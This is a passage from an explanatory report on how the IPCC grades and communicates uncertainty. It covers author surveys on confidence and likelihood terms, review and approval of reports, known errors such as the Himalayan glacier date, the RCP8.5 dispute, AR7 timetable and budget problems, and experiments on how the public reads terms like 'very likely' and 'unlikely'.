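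Some of the unevenness is reasonable. A physicist with hundreds of model runs can often calculate a probability, whereas someone studying why a city failed to build flood defences usually can't. The 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming shows how much authors' backgrounds matter. One chapter had 42% of the report's authors who had worked for Working Group I and 71% of the likelihood terms across all chapters.

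In 2017, Katharine Mach and colleagues, some of whom had helped run earlier assessments, compared AR4 with AR5 and found that authors graded more findings in AR5 and used a wider variety of terms. The trend continued in the special reports that followed. Summaries for policymakers averaged about 4 graded terms a page in AR4 and about 11 in the two special reports of 2019. *Uncertainty* attributes some of the growth to authors preparing for governments' questions at the approval meeting.

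A report that uses more of the terms is not necessarily graded more carefully. People who wrote the 2019 reports said in interviews that they worked under severe time pressure and that some teams added the terms only after writing most of the text. They also had to watch for the everyday use of "likely", which a reader could mistake for a probability of at least 66%.

Evidence that authors can't easily grade may also get less attention. *Uncertainty* gives the example of interpretive social science, such as detailed studies of why people accept or resist a change. If only graded statements can become key findings, this research is less likely to reach the summary, even when it is good.

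### How IPCC authors read the terms

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed people working on AR6 and its special reports. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, though this figure is rough because only 16 of them answered the question. The share was 69% among earth scientists and about half among life scientists, social scientists and engineers. One respondent doubted that the scales suited the social sciences, asking, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

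The survey also tested how authors convert evidence and agreement into confidence. They generally followed the guidance, choosing higher levels for stronger evidence and greater agreement, though evidence affected their choices slightly more than agreement did. But when both ratings were low, only 12% declined to give a confidence level, although nobody should have given one under the 2010 rules.

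Kause and colleagues then gave the authors a likelihood term with a confidence level and asked what range of probabilities it meant. They counted an answer as correct if it fell entirely within the official range.

| Phrase | Official range | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
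| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

This test is strict, because an author who answered 60% to 80% for "likely" would fail it even though the official boundaries are fuzzy. The survey was also done in 2018, early in AR6's preparation, and many respondents may never have worked on an IPCC report before. Even so, the respondents were about to apply the scale, and at best half their answers matched it. Lay readers, who have mostly never seen the table, are unlikely to do better.

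The most useful result is the difference between high and medium confidence. The authors' ranges were wider and closer to 50% with medium confidence than with high confidence. They seem to have treated medium confidence as a reason to trust the stated probability less and to adjust it themselves.

It is sensible for a reader to lower a finding's stated probability when confidence in it is only medium, but this counts the same doubt twice if the team that wrote the finding has already lowered it. Suppose a set of models gives an outcome a 95% probability, and two teams have only medium confidence in the models. One team might write "very likely (medium confidence)". The other might lower the probability and write "likely". If the second team also adds "medium confidence", a reader may lower the probability again.

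IPCC authors disagree about how the confidence and likelihood scales are related. Kause and colleagues cite interviews in which some authors treated the two as interchangeable, while others used confidence to judge the quality of the models or statistics behind a likelihood. The guidance reduces the problem by asking teams to have high confidence before they give a probability, but authors sometimes have good reasons to give one with less confidence, as with the ECS range.

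### The cautious average

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 3,191 graded terms in Working Group I's contribution to AR5, 1,979 of them confidence levels and 1,212 likelihoods. The average confidence level was medium. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence levels were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were either "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms, such as "very high confidence" and "virtually certain", made up no more than 8% of the total in any part of the report they compared.

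They conclude that the IPCC's language is remarkably conservative, given how strongly scientists agree that people are changing the climate. They blame the guidance, the complexity of the subject and pressure from people who attack climate science, which may make authors afraid of overstating anything.

The count of terms is useful, but it is weak evidence that the authors were too cautious, because it leaves out the most certain findings, which are stated as facts. For example, AR5's summary stated as a fact that the total radiative forcing was positive, so the count excludes that finding. It does include the summary's grades for ten separate influences on the forcing, of which four were high or very high confidence and six were medium or low.

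IPCC authors can also change the likelihood term by changing the range. AR6's likely range for ECS is narrower than its very likely range, although both express the same knowledge. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the "likely" range is the IPCC's most common choice, so many of the "likely" terms they counted reflect a convention. Testing whether the IPCC authors were too cautious would require checking how often the findings they called likely turned out to be true.

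Leaving out uncertain findings can mislead readers. In the 2019 special report on the ocean and ice, low-confidence findings were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the Summary for Policymakers. Space there is limited, and governments may ask why it includes findings that are so uncertain. But some of the most damaging possibilities are among the least understood. *Uncertainty* gives the example of AR4, which left rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its sea level assessment. The report noted the omission, but a planner who used only the published range would have missed a possible source of extra flooding.

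### AR7 and proposals for change

The IPCC appears to be using the 2010 guidance for its seventh assessment (AR7) too. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), written for two IPCC workshops held that February, still refers to it as the basis for confidence statements. The paper is not official IPCC policy, but one of its authors, Jim Skea, chairs the IPCC. Experts were due to review the first full draft of Working Group I's report between 10 August and 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026), so a new scale would now mean regrading findings already drafted.

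The rules for the special report on cities, the first report of the AR7 cycle, allow authors to use artificial intelligence for tasks such as searching and translation, but not to write the assessment or draw scientific conclusions.

In 2017, Mach and colleagues proposed a simpler system that would keep the likelihood scale but replace confidence with five descriptions of scientific understanding (limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust). "Medium confidence" can mean either that a few studies all agree or that there are many good studies and scientists disagree about what they mean. The proposed system would separate these two situations. More research of the same kind might resolve the first situation but not the second. However, the five terms do not form a single ranking, so a reader could not always tell which of two findings was more secure.

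Some decision theorists would link confidence to the width of a range instead. A team might have high confidence that ECS is between 1.5°C and 6°C, but only medium confidence in a range of 2°C to 5°C. A cautious planner could use the wider range, and someone who could tolerate being wrong could use the narrower one. This would make the relationship between the scales clearer, but as Kause and colleagues point out, IPCC authors currently do the reverse and give wider ranges when confidence is lower.

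Herrando-Pérez and colleagues want to put established facts in a separate category above all the others, so that readers would see grades on these as well as on uncertain findings. They also want the IPCC to show how its main conclusions depend on the thousands of smaller ones. This would make it harder for critics to present doubt about one detail as doubt about the whole.

The most recent proposal, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026), covers only studies that measure what a policy achieved after it took effect. The group includes Michael Mastrandrea, who was first author on the 2010 note. They argue that confidence statements often depend on expert judgement that nobody else could repeat. They propose basing these statements on systematic reviews, in which researchers search for all the relevant studies and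 select and assess them by published rules. Where no such review exists, they suggest intermediate steps that would still improve the grading.

The idea draws on medicine. In *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, Miersch and Minx propose borrowing from GRADE, a system that health researchers use to rate how certain a body of evidence is. Skea and colleagues list the five problems that GRADE reviewers usually look for. Applied to the claim that carbon taxes reduce emissions, they would lead to questions like these:

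| Problem | Question about carbon taxes |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Did the studies compare taxed places with similar untaxed ones? |
| Inconsistency | Did some studies find large cuts and others none? |
| Indirectness | Were the studies all from rich countries, when the claim is about the world? |
| Imprecision | Are the estimates too uncertain to distinguish a small cut from a large one? |
| Publication bias | Did researchers leave studies that found no effect unpublished? |

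A team that wrote down its answers to these questions would have most of a traceable account, and another team could check each answer. The two teams might still disagree about how much a problem matters, but they could see where they disagreed.

GRADE works best when many studies have asked similar questions, as they have about some climate policies. It would be harder to apply to equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), where researchers had to weigh evidence from ice ages, clouds and the temperature record against one another. Skea and colleagues describe GRADE as complementary to the IPCC's guidance and suggest it could help with more detailed advice for particular kinds of evidence.

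## Reviewing, approving and challenging a report

Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts of every IPCC report, and governments then negotiate the wording of its summary. These checks remove many mistakes, but a few serious ones have got through.

### From nominations to a final draft

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the scientists who lead the working groups choose from the nominees. For Working Group I's part of AR6, nominations closed in October 2017 and the leaders chose the team three months later. The IPCC counts 234 experts from 64 countries in the team. Thirty-one coordinating lead authors ran the chapters, 167 lead authors wrote most of the text, and 36 review editors checked that the authors properly considered comments. Of the team, 41% came from developing countries and economies in transition, and 63% were new to the IPCC.

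These volunteers assessed about 14,000 publications. According to IPCC figures, 1,891 experts and 47 governments then sent in 78,007 comments:

| Draft | Reviewers | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of the chapters | Experts | 23,462 |
| Second draft, with a draft summary | Experts and governments | 51,387 |
| Final draft of the summary | Governments | 3,158 |

Anyone can register as an expert reviewer by declaring relevant expertise, and some critics of climate science do. In a factsheet, the IPCC (2024) promises a written response to each comment on the chapter drafts. It later publishes the comments and responses, so a reader who doubts a sentence can see whether anyone questioned it and how the authors responded.

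Reviewers submitted an average of about 31 comments per page across the report's roughly 2,500 pages, but they read what interests them. A famous number may get hundreds of comments and a paragraph in a regional chapter only two or three.

### What governments can change

According to another IPCC (2024) factsheet, governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, and every government present has to agree to each sentence. They accept the chapters as comprehensive and balanced without negotiating the text. The approval meeting for AR6's volume on physical science ran online for two weeks in July and August 2021.

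At such a meeting, governments can reword, move or delete a sentence in the summary, or add one that the chapters support, but they cannot change the chapters' findings. Live Science notes that the authors can veto any text they consider inaccurate. *IPCC AR6 made easy*, a guide from the German climate service GERICS, likewise says that the authors decide whether a proposed amendment is scientifically correct.

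Authors may still edit a chapter after the approval meeting to make it consistent with the summary. In 1995 Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind the "discernible human influence" conclusion, revised it after the meeting, and the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC of corrupting its own review. The IPCC replied that Santer had been responding to comments from reviewers and governments, as its rules required.

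The veto stops false statements better than weak ones, because a weakened statement is usually still accurate. In 2007, scientists in Working Group II wanted to state with very high confidence that climate change was already affecting many natural systems. China and Saudi Arabia objected, and governments settled on a sentence with no confidence level. In 2014, governments removed figures from Working Group III's summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, but the underlying report kept them. Since one determined government can hold up a sentence, the meeting tends to make a summary more cautious than its chapters. Readers can compare the two to see what the summary lost.

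### The Himalayan glaciers

The best-known error in an IPCC report overstated how soon the Himalayan glaciers could disappear. Working Group II's volume of AR4, published in 2007, put the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 at "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The volume cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. WWF had taken the date, which no published research supported, from a 1999 *New Scientist* article that reported remarks by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain.

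The next sentence was a forecast that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. Both areas match those in a 1996 report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, but his forecast was for all glaciers outside the polar regions, by 2350.

A careful reader could have spotted the problem without knowing any of this. The same section gave the area of the Himalayan glaciers as 3 million hectares, which is 30,000 square kilometres, so they could not shrink to 100,000. The prediction that they would shrink to that size also contradicted the prediction that they would disappear. A nearby table listed the Pindari glacier as retreating 2,840 metres in 121 years, but gave the rate as 135 metres a year. The correct rate is about 23 metres a year, and the error apparently came from dividing by 21 instead of 121.

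Review failed to remove the claim. Japan's government asked how certain it was, and the writing team replied that it had made appropriate revisions, but the date stayed in. Like most of the people best able to judge the claim, the Austrian glaciologist Georg Kaser was working on a different volume, the one from Working Group I. He later said he had warned colleagues in 2006 that the claim was badly wrong.

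The error became public after India's environment ministry published a paper in November 2009 that disputed claims of rapid glacier loss. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". Graham Cogley, a geographer in Canada, traced the citations back to *New Scientist*, and in January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret. Cogley and three colleagues calculated in a letter to *Science* that the glaciers would have to melt 25 times as fast as they had between 1960 and 1999 to vanish by 2035.

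The claim was never in the Summary for Policymakers, and Working Group I's account of glaciers did not depend on it. But it had remained for more than two years in a report that the IPCC presented as thoroughly checked. Critics soon found another mistake in the same volume, which gave the share of the Netherlands below sea level as 55%. The Dutch government agency that supplied the figure had added together the 26% of the country that lies below sea level and another 29% that is at risk of flooding from rivers.

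### The 2010 review

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. A committee led by the economist Harold Shapiro published its report, *Climate Change Assessments*, that August. The committee judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that the IPCC's management had changed little while its task had grown much larger and more controversial.

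The committee concluded that authors had not considered reviewers' comments on the glaciers carefully enough and that the review editors had not made them do so. It wanted editors to pick out the most important criticisms and require detailed answers, instead of leaving authors to work through tens of thousands of comments that varied widely in value. It also wanted authors to flag unpublished sources, and asked the IPCC to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy and correct errors faster. The committee's criticism of how Working Group II had graded vague statements contributed to the 2010 guidance on confidence.

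Governments adopted many of these proposals over the next 15 months, and at a meeting in Kampala the IPCC (2011) revised its rules for reviewing and approving reports. Annexes to the rules now cover the use of literature and possible errors. Authors now have to judge the quality of any source that has not been peer reviewed, a rule that would probably have exposed the 2035 date. It would not have caught the wrong rate for the Pindari glacier, because a reviewer had to check the arithmetic to find that error.

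### Sea level and the case that scientists are too cautious

In the same year as the glacier error, Working Group I published a range for sea level rise that was probably too low. It projected 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, whereas the third assessment had given 0.09 to 0.88 metres by 2100. A reader comparing the two would have concluded that the worst case had become less severe.

The new range was calculated as if ice in Greenland and Antarctica would keep flowing into the sea at the 1993 to 2003 rate, with no future acceleration. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers there speeding up, but the computer models of the time could not reproduce this, and the report concluded that the published research did not support an estimate. Many users took only the upper end of the range, 0.59 metres, although the report added that this figure would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres, to up to about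 0.8 metres, if ice flow increased in proportion to temperature, and that larger values could not be excluded.

AR6 handled the same difficulty better. For the highest emissions scenario, it gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres of sea level rise by 2100 and added, with low confidence, that unstable ice sheets could bring the rise close to 2 metres. Planners therefore have a figure for the risk and know that little evidence supports it.

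In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues treat AR4's range as one example of a general habit of caution. They argue that scientists value restraint and demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one. Scientists lose credibility when they raise a false alarm, but when they miss a danger, many others have usually missed it too. Their other evidence includes Arctic sea ice, which shrank faster than models projected, and the carbon in thawing permafrost, which early projections left out.

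The explanation is plausible, but it rests on selected examples that mostly turned out worse than expected, so they cannot show how often scientists err in each direction. Past projections of global temperature do not fit the argument well. Among those that Hausfather and colleagues tested, the ones that clearly missed the observed warming were almost evenly split between predicting too much and too little.

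*Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (Törnqvist and Dangendorf, 2025) compared the IPCC's mid-1990s projection with the sea-level rise over the following 30 years. The projection implied a rise of nearly 8 centimetres, and about 9 occurred. It underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by about 2 centimetres, but other errors partly offset this. The charge of excessive caution therefore seems fair for processes that scientists understand poorly, such as ice-sheet flow, but much weaker for warming itself.

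### The Department of Energy's review

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen five people to write it: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, and two critics of climate models mentioned earlier, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They wrote it in about two months. The day it was published, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it in proposing to withdraw the "endangerment finding", its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding was the basis for limiting emissions from vehicles.

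The five authors accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the harm is smaller than most people think and that aggressive cuts could do more damage than good. These were some of their main claims, with the usual objections:

| Claim | Objection |
|---|---|
| Many models warm too much, and climate sensitivity may be low | AR6 had already corrected its projections for the hot models, and a low sensitivity fits only part of the evidence |
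| US tide gauges show no obvious acceleration in sea level rise | Single gauges are noisy; in satellite data the global rate roughly doubled between 1993 and 2023 |
| Most kinds of extreme weather in the US show no long-term trend | This is fair for hurricanes and tornadoes, but heavy rain has increased |
| Extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow | It does, but heat and drought offset the benefit for many crops |
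| US emission cuts would have an undetectably small effect on climate | The same is true of almost any single source, and the sum of the sources causes the warming |

That September, more than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a reply of over 400 pages. The scientists accused the five of citing selectively, cherry-picking data and using poor statistics or none. The five had cited Santer's work on the fingerprints of human influence, and he complained that they had misrepresented it. In its *Factchecks* series, Carbon Brief counted more than 100 false or misleading claims in the five's report.

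The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published their own assessment two weeks after Dessler and Kopp's. Their committee reviewed the EPA's 2009 finding and did not answer the five authors point by point. It concluded that the finding was accurate, that stronger evidence now supports it, and that the harm from greenhouse gases is "beyond scientific dispute".

The five authors were right that an assessment should face hostile criticism, and several of their statements about hurricanes match the IPCC's own findings. Their weakness was mostly what they left out. A team of five with similar views has nobody to point out missing studies, as outside reviewers do for the IPCC before publication. The department invited public comments only after the EPA had used the document, and it dissolved the group in September 2025 before the group had revised anything. A federal judge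 ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law on advisory committees. The EPA withdrew the endangerment finding the following month, relying mainly on legal arguments.

### The quarrel over RCP8.5

The five authors had also criticised the use of RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario that caused a public row in 2026. Researchers published it in 2011 as one of four pathways for climate models, and it represented roughly the 90th percentile of the scenarios published by then that assumed no climate policy. It did not look absurd at the time, because global carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%. Emissions growth then slowed, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, a middle scenario. RCP8.5 would have needed about five times as much coal by 2100.

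In April 2026 Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues published seven new scenarios for CMIP7. They judged emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "implausible" and dropped them, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. On 16 May President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

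McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather showed in *Factcheck* (2026), an article for Carbon Brief, that the post was mistaken on several points. The IPCC had admitted nothing, because it neither designed RCP8.5 nor wrote the new paper. Scientists working through CMIP develop the scenarios, and the IPCC's comments on them count no more than any other reviewer's. A scenario is an assumption about emissions, so retiring one does not show that climate models simulated its effects wrongly. The Associated Press (2026) also found that the post distorted the science. The doubt about RCP8.5 was not new either, since the opening chapter of AR6 had noted in 2021 that researchers considered such high emissions unlikely.

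The White House had made a better argument a year earlier, in an executive order of May 2025. It complained that federal agencies had used RCP8.5 misleadingly and that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. Scientists had indeed given that warning. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that it had "never been a likely outcome", yet some research papers called it "business as usual". Those papers exaggerated the damage to expect without new climate policies, and the IPCC's reviewers could not correct that in thousands of published papers.

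The new set of scenarios changes the top of the projected range a good deal:

| Highest scenario | Assessment | Warming late this century | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | AR5 | 4.3°C | 3.2–5.4°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | AR6 | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C |
| CMIP7 "high" | for AR7 | 3.3°C | 2.5–4.4°C |

The best estimate for SSP5-8.5, the old highest scenario, was 4.4°C, which is now the upper end of the range for the highest new scenario. Warming could also release more carbon dioxide and methane from natural sources than the scenarios assume, which would raise the forcing for the same human emissions. In the lowest new scenario, warming peaks at about 1.7°C, so the set no longer includes a scenario that keeps warming to 1.5°C without a significant overshoot. Van Vuuren estimates that the present course leads to 2.5°C to 3°C of warming.

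### AR7 without a timetable

The seventh assessment began in July 2023, and governments still have not agreed when its three main reports should appear. They failed to agree for the sixth time in October 2026, in Addis Ababa. They settled the timetable for earlier assessments with little difficulty.

The argument is about the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of progress, which ends at a UN climate summit in late 2028. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, lists many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries among those who want all three reports finished in time. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want longer, to reduce the burden of reviewing drafts, fill gaps in the research and let more people from developing countries take part. According to Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended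 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, the Addis Ababa meeting narrowed the choice to four options:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even under the fastest options, only the physical science report would be ready before then. The other two reports could inform the politicians at the summit but not the experts' earlier discussions.

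Some of the objections are hard to dismiss, since a small government office may have to read three long drafts in quick succession. But an observer from the Quaker UN Office pointed out that small island states, which have even fewer staff, had not raised the same concerns about capacity (Carbon Brief, *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history*, 2025). A majority at the Lima meeting favoured the faster schedule, but the IPCC decides by consensus, so a minority could block it.

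The dispute then spread to the budget. According to Carbon Brief, Saudi Arabia warned in Bangkok in March 2026 that postponing the timetable again could leave the budget unapproved. The IPCC was already short of money. In the first half of 2025, it received 1.2 million Swiss francs in contributions, about 1.7 million less than it spent. The United States, which has provided 30% of direct contributions over the IPCC's history, gave nothing in those months. PINA reported that by June 2026 the IPCC had received only 19% of that year's approved budget. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had told Inside Climate News in the spring that there should be enough money to finish the cycle except in some of the worst cases (*Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*).

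Governments agreed on neither a timetable nor a budget in Addis Ababa, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting described a "serious funding crisis". They met again online and settled a budget for 2027 early on 4 December, less than a month before the money would have stopped. They put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, accepts in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) that work can continue but "under very difficult conditions". Skea had warned that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. If he was right, it is probably already too late for all three to be ready for the stocktake.

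Authors have continued drafting, but there is now more research than they can read. In February 2026 the IPCC held workshops at the University of Reading on different systems of knowledge and on methods of assessment, including artificial intelligence. *Machine-learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies* (2021), by Max Callaghan and colleagues, had already shown one use for it. The team labelled a sample of abstracts by hand, trained a language model on the labels and used it to sort the rest. They found about 102,000 studies of observed climate impacts, with an uncertainty range of 65,000 to 164,000 because many abstracts are borderline and the model makes mistakes. A search like this might have revealed how little research supported the 2035 date in AR4, but a glaciologist would still have had to read the studies it found.

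## Putting probabilities into words people understand

Most people who come across an IPCC finding see a sentence or two containing a term such as "very likely", without the table that defines it. Since 2009, psychologists have tested how the public interprets these terms and whether another format would work better.

### How people read the terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability that the report's authors intended, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table defining its probability terms. Two more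 groups saw a range of numbers beside each term.

Among volunteers who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, fairly close to the official minimum of 90%, but a quarter of them put it below 70%. The median for "very unlikely" was 33%, far above the official maximum of 10% and the same as the median for "unlikely". Having the table one click away helped only slightly.

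In 2012 the team surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans, whose interpretations were much further off. *Verbal probabilities* (2019), by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, reports that on average they took "likely" to mean 54% and "unlikely" to mean 44%. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives averages of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely", apparently from the same survey. If so, the average interpretations of the four terms spanned only 21 percentage points, although the official definitions run from below 10% to above 90%.

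Answers can average 41% even if nobody answered near 41%. If two thirds of people took "very unlikely" to mean 20% and the rest misread the sentence and answered 83%, the average would be 41%. Some of the 2009 sentences were easy to misread, such as one about how unlikely it was that heatwaves would not become more frequent. However, Budescu's team found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term, so double negatives are probably not the main problem.

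The largest study, in 2014, used 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70%. Language and culture affect the size of the error. *Lost in translation?*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the official meanings and varied more.

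### The number beside the word

The 2014 study also tested a remedy. Half the participants could open the IPCC's table, as a reader of the report can. The other half saw the number in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gives the share of answers that fell inside the official range:

| Term | Official range | Table available | Number beside the term |
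|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

The number roughly doubled the share of correct answers for the two extreme terms. The table did little, mainly because people rarely looked at it. Wintle and colleagues report that participants clicked on the link only one time in eight. The number helped in all the samples, though by varying amounts, according to a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants.

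Even so, readers got about two thirds of the answers for the extreme terms wrong when the correct range was printed in front of them. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for SciDev.Net, that people's own judgement of the event may have influenced their answers. Someone who doubts that heatwaves will increase may be reluctant to write 95%, even when asked what the authors meant. The way the number is written may also matter. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist Adam Harris and others in which readers came closer to the intended meaning when the text gave both ends of the range, such as 66–100%, instead of "greater than 66%".

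Wintle's team ran its own experiment with 924 people, about half of them Australian, using sentences from US intelligence reports. The intelligence scale resembles the IPCC's, but its ranges do not overlap with one another. "Very unlikely" means 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "likely" 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. Each person gave a best estimate and a range, and the researchers measured how much that range overlapped the official one. For example, a person who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% shares 10 points with the official 5–20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap is 10 / 19, or 53%.

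| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Term only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the mouse is over the term | 40% | 65% |
| Number in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Again, fewer than half the people with a link to the table opened it. The scores are much higher than in the climate studies, partly because the intelligence scale is less extreme. For example, reading "very likely" as 80% is correct on that scale but not on the IPCC's. The participants had also signed up to hear about a research project, so they were probably more interested in such questions than most people. The IPCC could expect scores to rise if it put numbers in brackets, but probably not to 82%.

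Another remedy is to fit the ranges to how readers already understand the terms. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues started with the meanings that Americans in the 2014 study gave the four terms. They set the boundary between two neighbouring terms at the probability where people were equally inclined to use either. By their preferred method, "very likely" starts at 75%. Of British readers' answers, 50% fell inside the new ranges and 27% fell inside the IPCC's. For Australians the figures were 45% and 25%.

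Some of that improvement is automatic, because a 25-point range is easier to hit than a 10-point one. The new ranges also have two drawbacks that printing the number avoids. "Likely" would run from 40% to 75%, so authors could call an outcome likely when they thought it would probably not happen. And anyone comparing a new report with an old one would have to remember that "very likely" had changed its meaning.

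### Prior views and the event itself

Researchers disagree about how much people's opinions influence their reading of probability words. *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) reports that in the 2012 and 2014 studies, people with a stronger belief in climate change gave higher probabilities to predictions of it. The 2009 study found no consistent pattern, and Juanchich's team found almost none among 196 Americans and 198 British students. The bigger surveys could detect weaker effects, so prior views probably influence interpretation, but too little to explain most of the misunderstanding. In the 2012 survey, putting a number beside the word helped people whatever their politics.

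How people interpret a term like "unlikely" also depends on the event it describes. Juanchich and colleagues point out that a person might sensibly take an umbrella when rain is "unlikely" in London but leave it at home when rain is "unlikely" in Madrid, because rain is more common in London. People also tend to read a term as a higher probability when the outcome is very bad, according to *Lost in translation?*. If an IPCC author calls both a slightly wetter decade and the collapse of an ice sheet "unlikely", readers are therefore likely to interpret the word differently in each case, although the IPCC scale gives both the same range.

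Readings also differ considerably between samples. Among the Americans in the 2020 experiment, 65% of readings of "very unlikely" were inside the official range, compared with 44% among the British students. In the 2014 study, only 16% were, although people there could also open the table. The direction of the error is well established, but a single average, such as 62% for "very likely", is not a reliable measure of what the public thinks.

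### The trouble with "unlikely"

Two phrases can express the same probability but make people think about different outcomes. People asked to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the area will flood, because..." usually give a reason why it won't flood. When the sentence begins "There is a small possibility that the area will flood, because...", most give a reason why it might. All the IPCC's terms for probabilities below 33% are negative, meaning that they tend to make people think of reasons why something won't happen.

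In 2025 Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, reported eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one of them, 481 UK residents read climate forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility":

| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 24% | 19% |
| Gave a reason against the event | 97% | 20% |
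| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Matched the phrase to a sea-level rise that no model had produced | 60% | 11% |

Readers may infer disagreement from the word "unlikely", even when there was none, because it is a natural way to contradict someone who is too confident. In earlier research, people tended to call a 30% chance "unlikely" after somebody else had said 50%, but "a chance" after somebody had said 10%.

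The strength of the effect depends on the forecast. When 414 people read newspaper headlines, the wording greatly changed how many scientists they thought would agree with a forecast of rising temperature, but only slightly changed their estimates for a forecast of less rain. The effect was also weaker when the forecast went beyond what readers themselves expected.

Authors can avoid "unlikely" by describing the opposite outcome. Readers saw more agreement behind a forecast that warming was likely to be less than 2°C than behind one that it was unlikely to be more. But in a further experiment with 802 people, "likely" followed by "not" did no better than "unlikely", while "a small probability" and a plain "10–33%" both helped. Numbers seem to work like positive words, which is another reason to print them. None of the versions changed how concerned people felt about climate change.

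The 2020 experiments tested whether the choice of words affects decisions. Fifty-five people each played a landslide expert and decided 48 times whether to evacuate an area. They earned 20 points for a correct evacuation, lost 5 for a needless one, and lost 50 for failing to evacuate before a landslide. With positive words such as "a small probability", players failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of decisions, compared with 11% for the IPCC's terms. But the positive words also led to more needless evacuations (31% compared with 17%) and more wrong decisions overall.

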